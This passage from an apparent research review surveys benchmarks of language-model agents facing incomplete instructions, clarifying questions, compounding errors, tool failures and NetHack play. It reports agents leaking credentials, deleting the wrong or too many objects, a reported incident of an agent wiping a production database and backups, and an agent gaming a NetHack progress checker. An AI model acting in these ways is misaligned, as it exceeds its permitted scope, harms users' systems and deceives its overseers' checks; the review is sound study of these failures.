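| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but they also asked questions more than twice as often. If those questions had been answered, the agents would probably have done better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. A missing goal is fairly obvious, whereas an agent can start work on "a suitable summary" without asking what would be suitable. Even so, the agents asked nothing in about two thirds of the runs with a missing goal.

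Repeated runs give some idea of how much the agents were guessing. When the goal was ambiguous, an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.7% of cases, and all three times in 10.8%. If each attempt had been an independent guess with a 25% chance of success, the figures would have been about 58% and 1.6%. The remaining clues therefore seem to have led the agent to the right reading fairly reliably in some tasks and hardly helped in others.

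The estimates in the last column are probably too optimistic. They assume that each reply supplied all the missing information, and they don't count any rules the agent broke before it asked.

Good results with full instructions were a poor guide to the rest:

| Model | Success, full instructions | Success, incomplete instructions | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
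| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 13.6% | 6.8% |

The harness also influenced how often a model asked questions. With incomplete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in another called OpenClaw. Across all models, NullClaw's success rate was 19.9%, below the Codex harness's 22.2%. If the questions had been answered, the estimated success rates would have been 36.0% for NullClaw and 29.6% for Codex. Leaving questions unanswered therefore ranked the harness whose agents asked most often below one that may be less useful in practice, much as the ask-or-act calculation predicts. However, the evidence for this comes from one harness, since agents in the other three asked about equally often.

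### Rules that nobody stated

Agents with missing constraints finished as many tasks as agents with full instructions, but none of the runs with missing constraints counted as a success. The agents could finish because a constraint only limits how they may do the work, and the request still described the result and how to submit it. When the goal is missing, the agent has no description of what to make.

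Whether the zero is fair to the agents depends on what replaced the missing constraints in the request. In one task, the agent must find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and describes the tool that fetches the packet as exposing credentials and "not needed". In the version with missing constraints, Huang and colleagues removed the ban and described the tool as getting "the complete validation packet for this task". They also told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appeared useful. An agent that did so was following its instructions and broke a rule it could not have known about. The guidelines for drafting the other tasks allowed similar encouragement.

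The 0.0% is therefore an unfair measure of the agents' judgement, since a human assistant who opened the packet after reading that request would hardly deserve blame. It is a more reasonable measure of what happens to users who forget to state a rule, because the credentials leak whether or not the agent is to blame. The agents could also have passed by using only what the task required, since they could have scheduled the meeting without the packet, but they showed almost no such restraint. In a closer analysis of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of runs with missing constraints, compared with 0.7% with full instructions.

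The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat better test, but still imperfect. The agent was told not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the packet was presented as something used to complete the submission. An agent could take the warning seriously and still open the packet, because nothing in the tool's description showed that it was secret.

When agents were given full instructions, 98.7% of runs complied with all the rules. Writing the rules down therefore protects a user far more reliably than hoping the agent will ask about them.

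### Acting on the wrong object

A fairer test gives the agent instructions with a gap it can see. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) does this with the benchmark UnderSpecBench. Its 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and include deleting old branches of code and undoing a release. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the main database and backups of the company PocketOS.

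Each task has 32 wordings, which differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stay the same. In the vaguest wordings, the user calls the object something like "the old one", which fits several objects the agent can find. A program compares the state of the system before and after each run.

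The table gives percentages of all runs. "Wrong object" and "too broad" overlap, because an agent can make both mistakes at once.

| Harness and model | Right action only | Wrong object | Too broad | Either mistake | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
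| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

Ji and colleagues summarise the mistakes as affecting 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The mistakes affected 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

DeepSeek-V4 finished the most tasks correctly and also made the most mistakes, because it nearly always acted. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for a right action, −20 for a mistake and −1 for an unanswered question, it averages −5.6 per run, the worst of the five agents. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code does best, with −3.7. All five averages are negative, so on these payoffs a user would have been better off without any of the agents. The payoffs are only an illustration, and DeepSeek-V4 would score higher than Haiku 4.5 if the penalty for a mistake were less than about 10, roughly the reward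 for a right action.

Vague descriptions of the object reduced accuracy the most. When an agent acted, it took the right action and no other in 67.9% of runs with a precisely named object, but in only 8.6% with the vaguest description. Agents acted only a little less often with the vaguest description, in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% for a precise name. They handled vague verbs better, presumably because a clearly identified object often suggests what the user wants done with it.

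Agents acted about as often when a mistake could do more harm, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones, and none of the five configurations responded much to the difference. Under the ask-or-act calculation, they should need more certainty when the possible harm is greater. However, the test compared only two levels of harm, which differed only in wording, so a more vivid warning might have had more effect.

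As in *AM-Bench*, the results depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this by adding a question tool to OpenCode.

Their scoring accepts only one right action per task, and some judgements about what counts as too broad are debatable. They also switched off the confirmation prompts that many companies would leave on. The rates therefore apply to unsupervised agents and don't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use.

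### What each question gains

Neither benchmark lets an agent benefit from its questions. *LHAW*, published by Scale AI in February 2026, gives agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knows the original task and what is missing from it. A language model created the 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. The results below are for the 100 tasks that involve using a variety of software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded.

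| Model | Original task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

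The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions in all runs. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. (For Gemini 3 Pro, the main results give a gain of 26 points and a breakdown in the appendix gives 31.)

The drop from the original tasks is weak evidence of how often missing information causes failure in ordinary work. The researchers kept only original tasks that three of the models could solve, and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had failed them in every trial. The recovery is more informative. Agents regained most of the lost success when they could ask questions, though no model returned to its original score.

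The models differed far more on 100 incomplete programming tasks. With a tool for asking questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its rate of full success rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its average score for partial progress rose by 7 points when the tool was available. Without any answers, that rise must come from chance or a side effect of the tool. GPT-5.2's partial-progress score rose by a similar 8.1 points, so that measure can't show that its questions helped. Its 22-point gain in full success is much harder to attribute to chance.

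Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail entirely made them more likely to notice the gap. This agrees with *AM-Bench*, where agents asked questions at a higher rate when the goal was missing.

The researchers varied how disruptive questions would be by telling Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. When the user was supposedly sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 per question, less than half the average for the first 124. A model can evidently adjust how much it asks when told how disruptive its questions would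 be. The executive would probably accept the smaller gain in exchange for fewer interruptions, while a user with a lot at stake might prefer the extra questions.

### Training agents to ask

The agents' questions were often poor. A language model reviewed the *LHAW* runs that contained questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for more than it needed in 38% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash had asked for too little in 31%.

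Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give a model a separate reward for each. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging copy of the model to predict the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

Suppose someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the question "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The question "Could you provide more context?" may only lead the user to repeat the request, and then the gain is zero.

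The reward for timing uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The answer score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1.

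| Version of the model | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses, prompt only | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained, reward for right answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| … plus reward for informative questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| … plus reward for timing | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
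| … plus both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Always asking clarifying questions was worse than never asking them, partly because the questions interfered when the query was already clear. When the model could choose whether to ask but had not been trained to make that choice, it asked more about clear queries than about ambiguous ones.

The row for right answers alone complicates the argument about grading. The simulated user replied to questions during that training, so a good question could raise the model's score, but the model asked about fewer than one in eleven ambiguous queries. It had started from a version that never asked. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking can raise its score. Better grading may therefore need to be combined with direct encouragement to ask.

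The fully trained model still asks too much for some uses. Of every 1,000 queries in this collection, about 160 are ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of those and on 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. On two collections of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4%. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and only for answering questions, so the results don't show whether an agent that can delete files would learn the same restraint.

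Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, come closer to that setting. They trained a small model to work alongside an agent in simulated customer service and ask the customer questions when the result of a tool call suggests that information is missing. The model was again rewarded for raising the probability of the right answer, here a description of the customer's true goal. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions. A more forthcoming customer would have let the model earn rewards with generic questions.

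| Model that asks the questions | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The airline agent did worse when it asked questions that another model rated highly, so well-phrased questions are not necessarily useful. The improvement from information gain is small. With only 50 airline tasks, 3 points amount to one or two tasks, though each figure is an average of three runs. Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7% across five agents, for 0.3 extra steps per task.

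The two methods differ in which model measures the gain. Deng and colleagues use the same model they are training. When Li and colleagues tried that, their model's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. The tasks and models differ too much to say which choice is better in general.

Developers who only rent access to a model can't train it, and KnowNo needs option scores that many providers don't reveal. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore uses a prompt to get two numbers from the model at every step, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request. Confidence alone isn't enough because an agent that reports low confidence might be facing a hard choice among many similar shirts, or a user who hasn't given a size or colour, and only the user can supply those missing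 details. If the uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user for clarification.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which the model asked one. On the household tasks, using two separate scores instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 by 73%. The gain was 36% over a version in which the agent could also see its earlier scores. But when half the tasks are incomplete, F1 penalizes unnecessary questions only lightly, and an agent that asks every time scores 0.67. It would score 0.28 if only 16% were incomplete, as in the financial queries. A threshold that does well on the balanced test could therefore make an agent ask too often and annoy people whose requests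 are mostly clear.

None of these methods accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. KnowNo allows the same error rate for every instruction, the training rewards do not depend on the stakes, and Matsnev's threshold is fixed. Ji and colleagues suggest training models to be more careful with irreversible actions, and having the harness or operating system require confirmation for those actions regardless of what the model decides.

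Confirmations lose their value when users see too many. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those approvals are no doubt correct, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the prompts. In the example with two readings, suppose the agent proposes the likelier one and the user agrees without checking. The agent is still right only 70% of the time, so the exchange is worth 1 − 1 = 0, less than if it had acted without asking.

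## From 2025: language-model agents when tools and environments misbehave

An agent can understand a request and still misread the situation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved a list of the files in a folder to a text file, so the command printed nothing on the screen. The agent took the blank screen to mean that there were no files and answered "0".

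That run ended there, but in a longer task the mistaken conclusion would have stayed in the context and influenced later steps. For example, if a database agent doesn't exclude deleted records when it builds its first table, later totals from that table will be too high, and no query will return an error.

A wrong assumption can also persist outside an agent's context window. In *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover, and built a program that predicted the effects of its actions. In one game it experimented too little in the early levels, so the program carried a wrong rule into a later level.

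Agents may also settle on a belief after very little evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. The language models tended to pick one in the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. A standard algorithm that occasionally retried the other option usually came to prefer the better agent.

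### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Real agents can do better than this because they repair some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes half of them, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error and its chance of success rises to 61%. Errors also tend to cluster in hard tasks. If an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of all its tasks.

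Agents can also become less reliable as a task goes on, because a longer history gives them more to keep track of and contains more earlier mistakes that can mislead them. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of the first 50 steps right and a 98% chance for each of the last 50, its chance of getting all 100 right is only about 22%.

In one of Wang, Bai and colleagues' tests, success fell much more steeply with task length than it would if errors were independent. GPT-5-mini planned the movements of two simulated robot arms and succeeded in 92.6% of short tasks, 40.7% at the next length and 7.4% at the longest. With independent failures, success would fall to 41% only after about twelve short tasks in a row, and the tasks in this test grew by much less than that. Combining tasks creates new demands, and in one run an arm went to pick up a second cube while still holding the first.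 The model also wrote its whole plan in advance, so it could not correct the plan along the way.

### Finding another way when a tool fails

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents recover when a tool becomes unavailable. Its 830 test problems and 4,450 functions were built from a collection of database questions. Each problem had at least two solutions, including one that used a single function and one that used a chain of functions. The agent had to search for suitable functions, write code to call them, and read the results.

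In the harder version, the software disabled the function the agent first tried to solve the problem with. The agent received an error message saying that the function was unavailable, with a suggestion to try a different one. There was always another way to solve the problem.

| Model | Success, no failures | Success, function disabled | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
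| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Qwen 2.5 still fell from 71.1% to 47.7% when the researchers added hints to make the questions clearer, so ambiguous questions do not explain the drop.

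Larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generally solved more problems than smaller ones, but they also did worse when a function was disabled. In December 2025, another group analysed 900 recorded runs on file, text, spreadsheet and database tasks and found that size explained little of the difference between models. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion, on some tasks that involved uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 was more reliable than either, which the researchers attributed mostly to its reinforcement learning after pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause because the three models differ in many ways.

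Much of the difficulty in *Hell or High Water* was finding the alternative. The agents had to search thousands of functions, whereas a classical planner that replans already has every operator in its description. In more than half of each model's failed tasks, the right function never appeared in the search results. When the prompt listed only the three relevant functions, a function failure lowered Qwen 2.5's success rate only slightly, but with 81 irrelevant functions added, the rate fell below 40%. The drops in the table therefore partly measure how well the agents search, as well as how willing they are to change plans.

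When only useless functions were available, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. All of these failures were loud, in Kraishan's sense. A function that returned a plausible wrong value would have given the agent much less reason to look for another function.

### Straying from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) investigated why an agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. It used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models from 2025 attempted each of 108 realistic tasks three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

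For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, which are those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's adherence to the usual path is

adherence = (usual tools that the run used) / (all tools that are usual, used, or both)

In one task, the three usual tools were for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task complete. A run that used all three and one tool outside this set would score 3/4, while a run that used only the data-fetching tool and one outside tool would score 1/4.

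Successful attempts averaged 0.06 higher than failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Lee concludes that straying from the usual path causes failure. Comparing each model with itself rules out the explanation that better models both use the usual tools and succeed more often. But the study did not directly randomize which tools the agents used. Misreading a file, for example, could cause an agent both to try unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that the data cannot exclude such a hidden cause.

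The timing also leaves the cause of the gap in adherence unclear. The gap was close to zero halfway through the runs, 0.015 at three quarters, and 0.039 at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but failure could also produce the gap, because a failing agent may never reach the point of using the tools that finish the task. Two of the three usual tools in the example write the result and declare completion, so a run that got stuck for any reason would score low.

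Lee also found that unusual calls tend to follow one another. After an unusual call, the chance that the next would be unusual rose from a baseline of about 18% to about 41%, though the agent still returned immediately to a usual tool more often than not. If these calls are errors, the errors are not independent. But they may not be errors, since some jobs need several calls to the same unusual tool.

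Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not from restarting runs. Attempts in the sample succeeded about 49% of the time, so restarting without guidance might provide about half of the gain. The sample also includes only tasks that the language model sometimes solved. In 65% of all combinations, all three attempts failed, and a monitor could not identify those tasks in advance. Lee proposes a better test, which would copy each run partway through, steer one copy back towards the usual tools and leave the other alone.

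Agents also stray from their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three 2026 models write a plan and then act. The agents carried out the steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Extra actions between steps did not count against them. On web tasks, Qwen3.6 followed about 66% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with more than ten steps.

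Success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when software made agents follow the structure of their plans. Some of the gain probably came from having more attempts, because the method that worked best on those tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Departing from a plan can still be sensible when an agent finds something unexpected.

### Failing to look and failing to use what was found

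Agents also fail because they do not look for information they need, or do not use it once they find it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, call these exploration errors and exploitation errors. Their agents move around a grid and discover what a cell contains only by entering it. Some tasks cannot be completed until others are done. For example, an agent might find the stove before the pasta and have to return to the stove. In the main tests, arbitrary symbols replace such names, so the agent cannot use them to guess how the tasks are related.

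At every step, a program works out which destinations would be useful. These can be unvisited cells at the edge of the explored area or known places where a task is ready to complete. If the goal itself is ready, it is the only useful destination. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. It counts as an exploration error if only unvisited cells were useful, an exploitation error if only known places were, and both if both kinds of destination were useful.

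This test can miss an agent that wanders between several destinations, because almost every move brings it closer to one of them. In that case the program also calculates a score:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, e counts uses of the same passage beyond two, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond two. A move that raises S is an error. If an agent walks round a block of four familiar cells, S stays at 0 for three moves and rises to 1 when the fourth closes the loop. The program can therefore identify errors without the best route, and it does not penalise an agent for choosing a different reasonable one.

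Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. This is partly due to the task design, because an agent that has not found the necessary places cannot finish and has few chances to misuse what it knows. Exploitation errors may still matter in other work. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every task, so these maps no longer challenge the best models.

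Weaker models improved when the harness kept a record of the map and the tasks for them. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Both also made fewer errors of each kind, which suggests that they had been losing track of earlier observations.

An agent can keep revisiting the same areas even when it has a map. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests agents that see only part of an image at a time. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% with a map, while Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly and rarely revisited areas.

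Searching also proved harder than choosing in *You Know What I Mean* (2026), where agents have to find the item someone refers to in a conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once agents had found it, they chose correctly in 87% to 91% of cases.

Repeating a test can be the right choice when measurements are unreliable. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of simulated laboratory tests with noisy results. A high reading could mean a good candidate or a lucky measurement, so the models had to divide their tests between new candidates and promising old ones. Three models spent most of their tests on repeats. In one simulation, another model relied too much on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of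 untried candidates reduced the repeats, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better.

Training can also help. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model trained only to complete household tasks did much worse when the researchers altered the environment. Training that also rewarded exploration reduced this drop in performance.

### Sorting failures into types

The right remedy depends on the type of failure, but reading thousands of long traces takes people a great deal of time. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore used a language model as a judge. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, of which 1,995 failed. (One caption in the paper names two older models, but its counts match these.) The judge sorted the failures into seven types:

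- Environment: the agent misses a change or an error in its surroundings.
- Instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misunderstands part of it.
- False assumption: the agent treats a guess as a fact.
- Planning error: it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- Catastrophic forgetting: it ignores an earlier constraint that is often still in its context.
- Memory limitation: the information it needs no longer fits in the context.
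- History error accumulation: an early mistake spreads through later steps.

Planning errors were the most common type for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations came second for GPT-5-mini, at 18.3%, and environment failures came second for Claude, at 32.5%.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its labels with those of one human expert on 40 traces. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

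κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of traces and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The judge and the expert reached 0.84, while two human experts reached only 0.61. The higher figure may mean that the judge drew the boundaries as one expert did, but it does not show that those boundaries were right, since the experts often disagreed about them.

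Forty traces also give fewer than six per type on average, and probably none of the rarest. The judge labelled only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks as history error accumulation, about one run, and none on the other tasks. This is weak evidence of how often early mistakes spread, because in the paper's worked examples the label depends on the nearest cause at the point where the run goes wrong. A false assumption that spoils twenty later steps can still be labelled a false assumption. To measure accumulation, researchers could correct the first mistake in a copy of the run and see whether the later ones disappear.

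## The three kinds of agent compared on the same tests

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of agent on tasks that suited it. CoinRun agents, for example, never had to interpret a request. The main exception was the set of 360 planning tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best planners. Researchers have also tested more than one kind of agent on the dungeon game NetHack, the crafting tasks of NovelGym and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

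### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison can be unfair even when every agent gets the same task. Suppose the three household robots tidy a kitchen that is new to all of them, and the planner does best. Its designer may have visited beforehand and entered every object in the planner's description of the kitchen. The planner may have received a list of objects while the policy had to work from camera images. The testers may have given the language-model agent only a few seconds for each decision, or stopped the policy from learning in the new kitchen. Differences in prior knowledge, interface, computing budget or the chance to adapt can each determine the result, whatever the merits of planning.

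Budgets are especially hard to equalise because there is no agreed way to convert between the resources each kind of agent uses. A symbolic agent takes its designers' time, a reinforcement-learning agent takes training steps, and a language-model agent costs money at every call, on top of its pretraining.

The same change may also be newer to some agents than to others. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines something as novel to an agent if the agent has not met it before and cannot derive it from what it knows. If the testers replace a room with its mirror image, an agent that relied on the old layout has to relearn its route, while one that senses the distance to nearby objects may hardly be affected.

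Making the conditions completely equal would make the comparison pointless, though, because a planner can't plan without operators and a language model is useless without its pretraining. A study can still report these conditions for each agent, so that readers can judge which of them might explain the result.

### NetHack: written rules, trained policies and language models

NetHack is a 1987 game in which a character must descend through about 50 dungeon levels, fetch an amulet and escape with it. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, death is permanent, and the software generates a new dungeon for each game. Players see only part of their surroundings, so NetHack is a good test of acting under uncertainty. The new dungeons all come from the same generator, so, like new CoinRun levels, they are not a distribution shift.

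*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition open to hand-written programs, trained neural networks and mixtures of the two. In the final round, each submission played up to 4,096 games, and the character's role changed from game to game. Some roles, such as the Valkyrie, are much easier than others, such as the Tourist. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won and then by median score.

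No entry won a game of NetHack. Hand-written programs took the top three places, and the best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300. This was nearly three times the median of RAPH, the best entry in the neural-network track. Even RAPH relied heavily on hand-written rules to choose among skills such as eating and exploring, and it used reinforcement learning only for fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between symbolic and neural entries, perhaps because it does not count hybrids as neural.

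AutoAscend records the levels it has visited, the monsters it has seen and the items it carries, and uses this record to choose a strategy. A more urgent strategy can interrupt the current one. For example, AutoAscend stops exploring to fight a monster, and stops fighting if it is seriously injured. It eats corpses that are fresh and safe, turns to its rations when hungry, and prays when close to fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

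The symbolic agent's developers could write down what experienced players know, whereas a trained policy had to learn it from rewards that seldom showed which earlier choice had mattered. Hambro and colleagues note that nobody had a good way to give a reinforcement-learning agent the contents of a NetHack guide. The Kakao Brain team trained its agents from scratch, with separate policies for five of the roles and 10 billion training steps per policy.

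Lack of knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Piterbarg and colleagues had AutoAscend play many games, recorded which strategy it was following at each moment, and trained networks on the recordings. Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural agents when it learned only from recorded games, and 25% higher when it could also practise. But scaling up alone did not close the gap with the best hand-written programs.

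### How the games end

Quitting was the most common ending for the top three hand-written programs and for RAPH. It ended 34% of AutoAscend's games and 46% of RAPH's. The next most common causes were starvation and weak animals such as jackals, giant bats and sewer rats, each of which ended 3% to 5% of games.

Some entrants had their agents quit a game once the score was high enough, which left more of the evaluation's limited time for other games. This made sense because the ranking used the median score. If three games score 2,000, 5,000 and 30,000, raising the best score to 300,000 leaves the median at 5,000. Some agents also stayed on the first dungeon level, where weak characters are safer but run out of food. The ranking rewarded play that made winning less likely, as points did in the boat race, but here people found the exploit instead of the agent.

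*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another loophole, which a trained agent found in a 2024 experiment. Martin Klissarov and others rewarded the agent for what a language model rated as progress in NetHack. On the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, the agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. It did so by making its own character hallucinate, which changes how creatures look. The software checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent's character, so it counted a hallucinated Oracle as a success.

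Language models without special training did very badly at first. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave models a text description of the surroundings, a map made of text characters, a list of actions and the last 16 observations. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that the score uses records of human games to estimate how likely a human player would be to win after reaching the same dungeon level and experience level. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 1.5%.

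GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called this very dangerous when asked. In 2021, rotten food also killed 5% of the characters played by the fourth-placed hand-written program and 6% of those played by the third-placed neural entry. The causes probably differed. A hand-written program may lack a reliable rule for judging a corpse's age, and a trained policy may never have learned that eating the corpse led to death. GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when choosing an action. It also had only 16 past observations to refer to, so it may have lost track of when the monster died.

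### NetHack in 2026

Newer models do better. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six language models play ten games per round. Between rounds, each model reviewed its games and revised its notes and Python tools for the next round, but its weights did not change. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 2,000 points over the first three rounds and about 6,000 over the last five, after 40 revisions. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

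It would be wrong to conclude from the 6,000 that a language model has overtaken AutoAscend.

| | AutoAscend, 2021 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | All roles in rotation | Valkyries only |
| Games | Up to 4,096 per submission | 10 per round |
| Knowledge of NetHack | Rules from its developers | Pretraining, an expert guide, and its own notes and tools |
| Result | Median of 5,300 | Mean of about 6,000 in the last five rounds |

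Both scoring differences favour Opus 5.5, because Valkyries are among the easiest characters and a few very good games can raise a mean far above the median. In the round after its tenth revision, Opus 5.5 averaged 9,015, but its three best games supplied 69% of the points and the other seven averaged about 4,000. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000. Running AutoAscend on the same Valkyrie games would allow a direct comparison, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

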